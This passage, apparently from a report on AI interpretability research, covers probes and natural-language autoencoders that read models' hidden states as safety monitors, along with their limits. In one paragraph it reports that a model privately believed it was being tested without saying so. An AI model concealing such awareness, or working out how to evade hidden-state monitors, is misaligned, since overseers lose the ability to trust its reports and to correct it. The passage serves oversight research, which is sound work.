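Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easy task, helped with some of these problems but did not reliably solve any of them. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can stay hidden, because developers most need unsupervised methods where they lack the labels to test them.

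### Internal monitors in use

Developers already read hidden states for purposes other than grading answers. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, probes are now part of the safeguards against misuse of frontier models. This is an easier task for a probe, because experts can usually recognize a dangerous request and label it reliably.

Anthropic also uses tools that describe hidden states in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a hidden state into a short text and another to rebuild the hidden state from that text, with higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

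The method needs no labels, but the reward does not directly require the text to be a faithful explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other techniques, such as changing the prompt. A team using the tool to find out why a judge chose an answer would need to make similar checks.

Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states.
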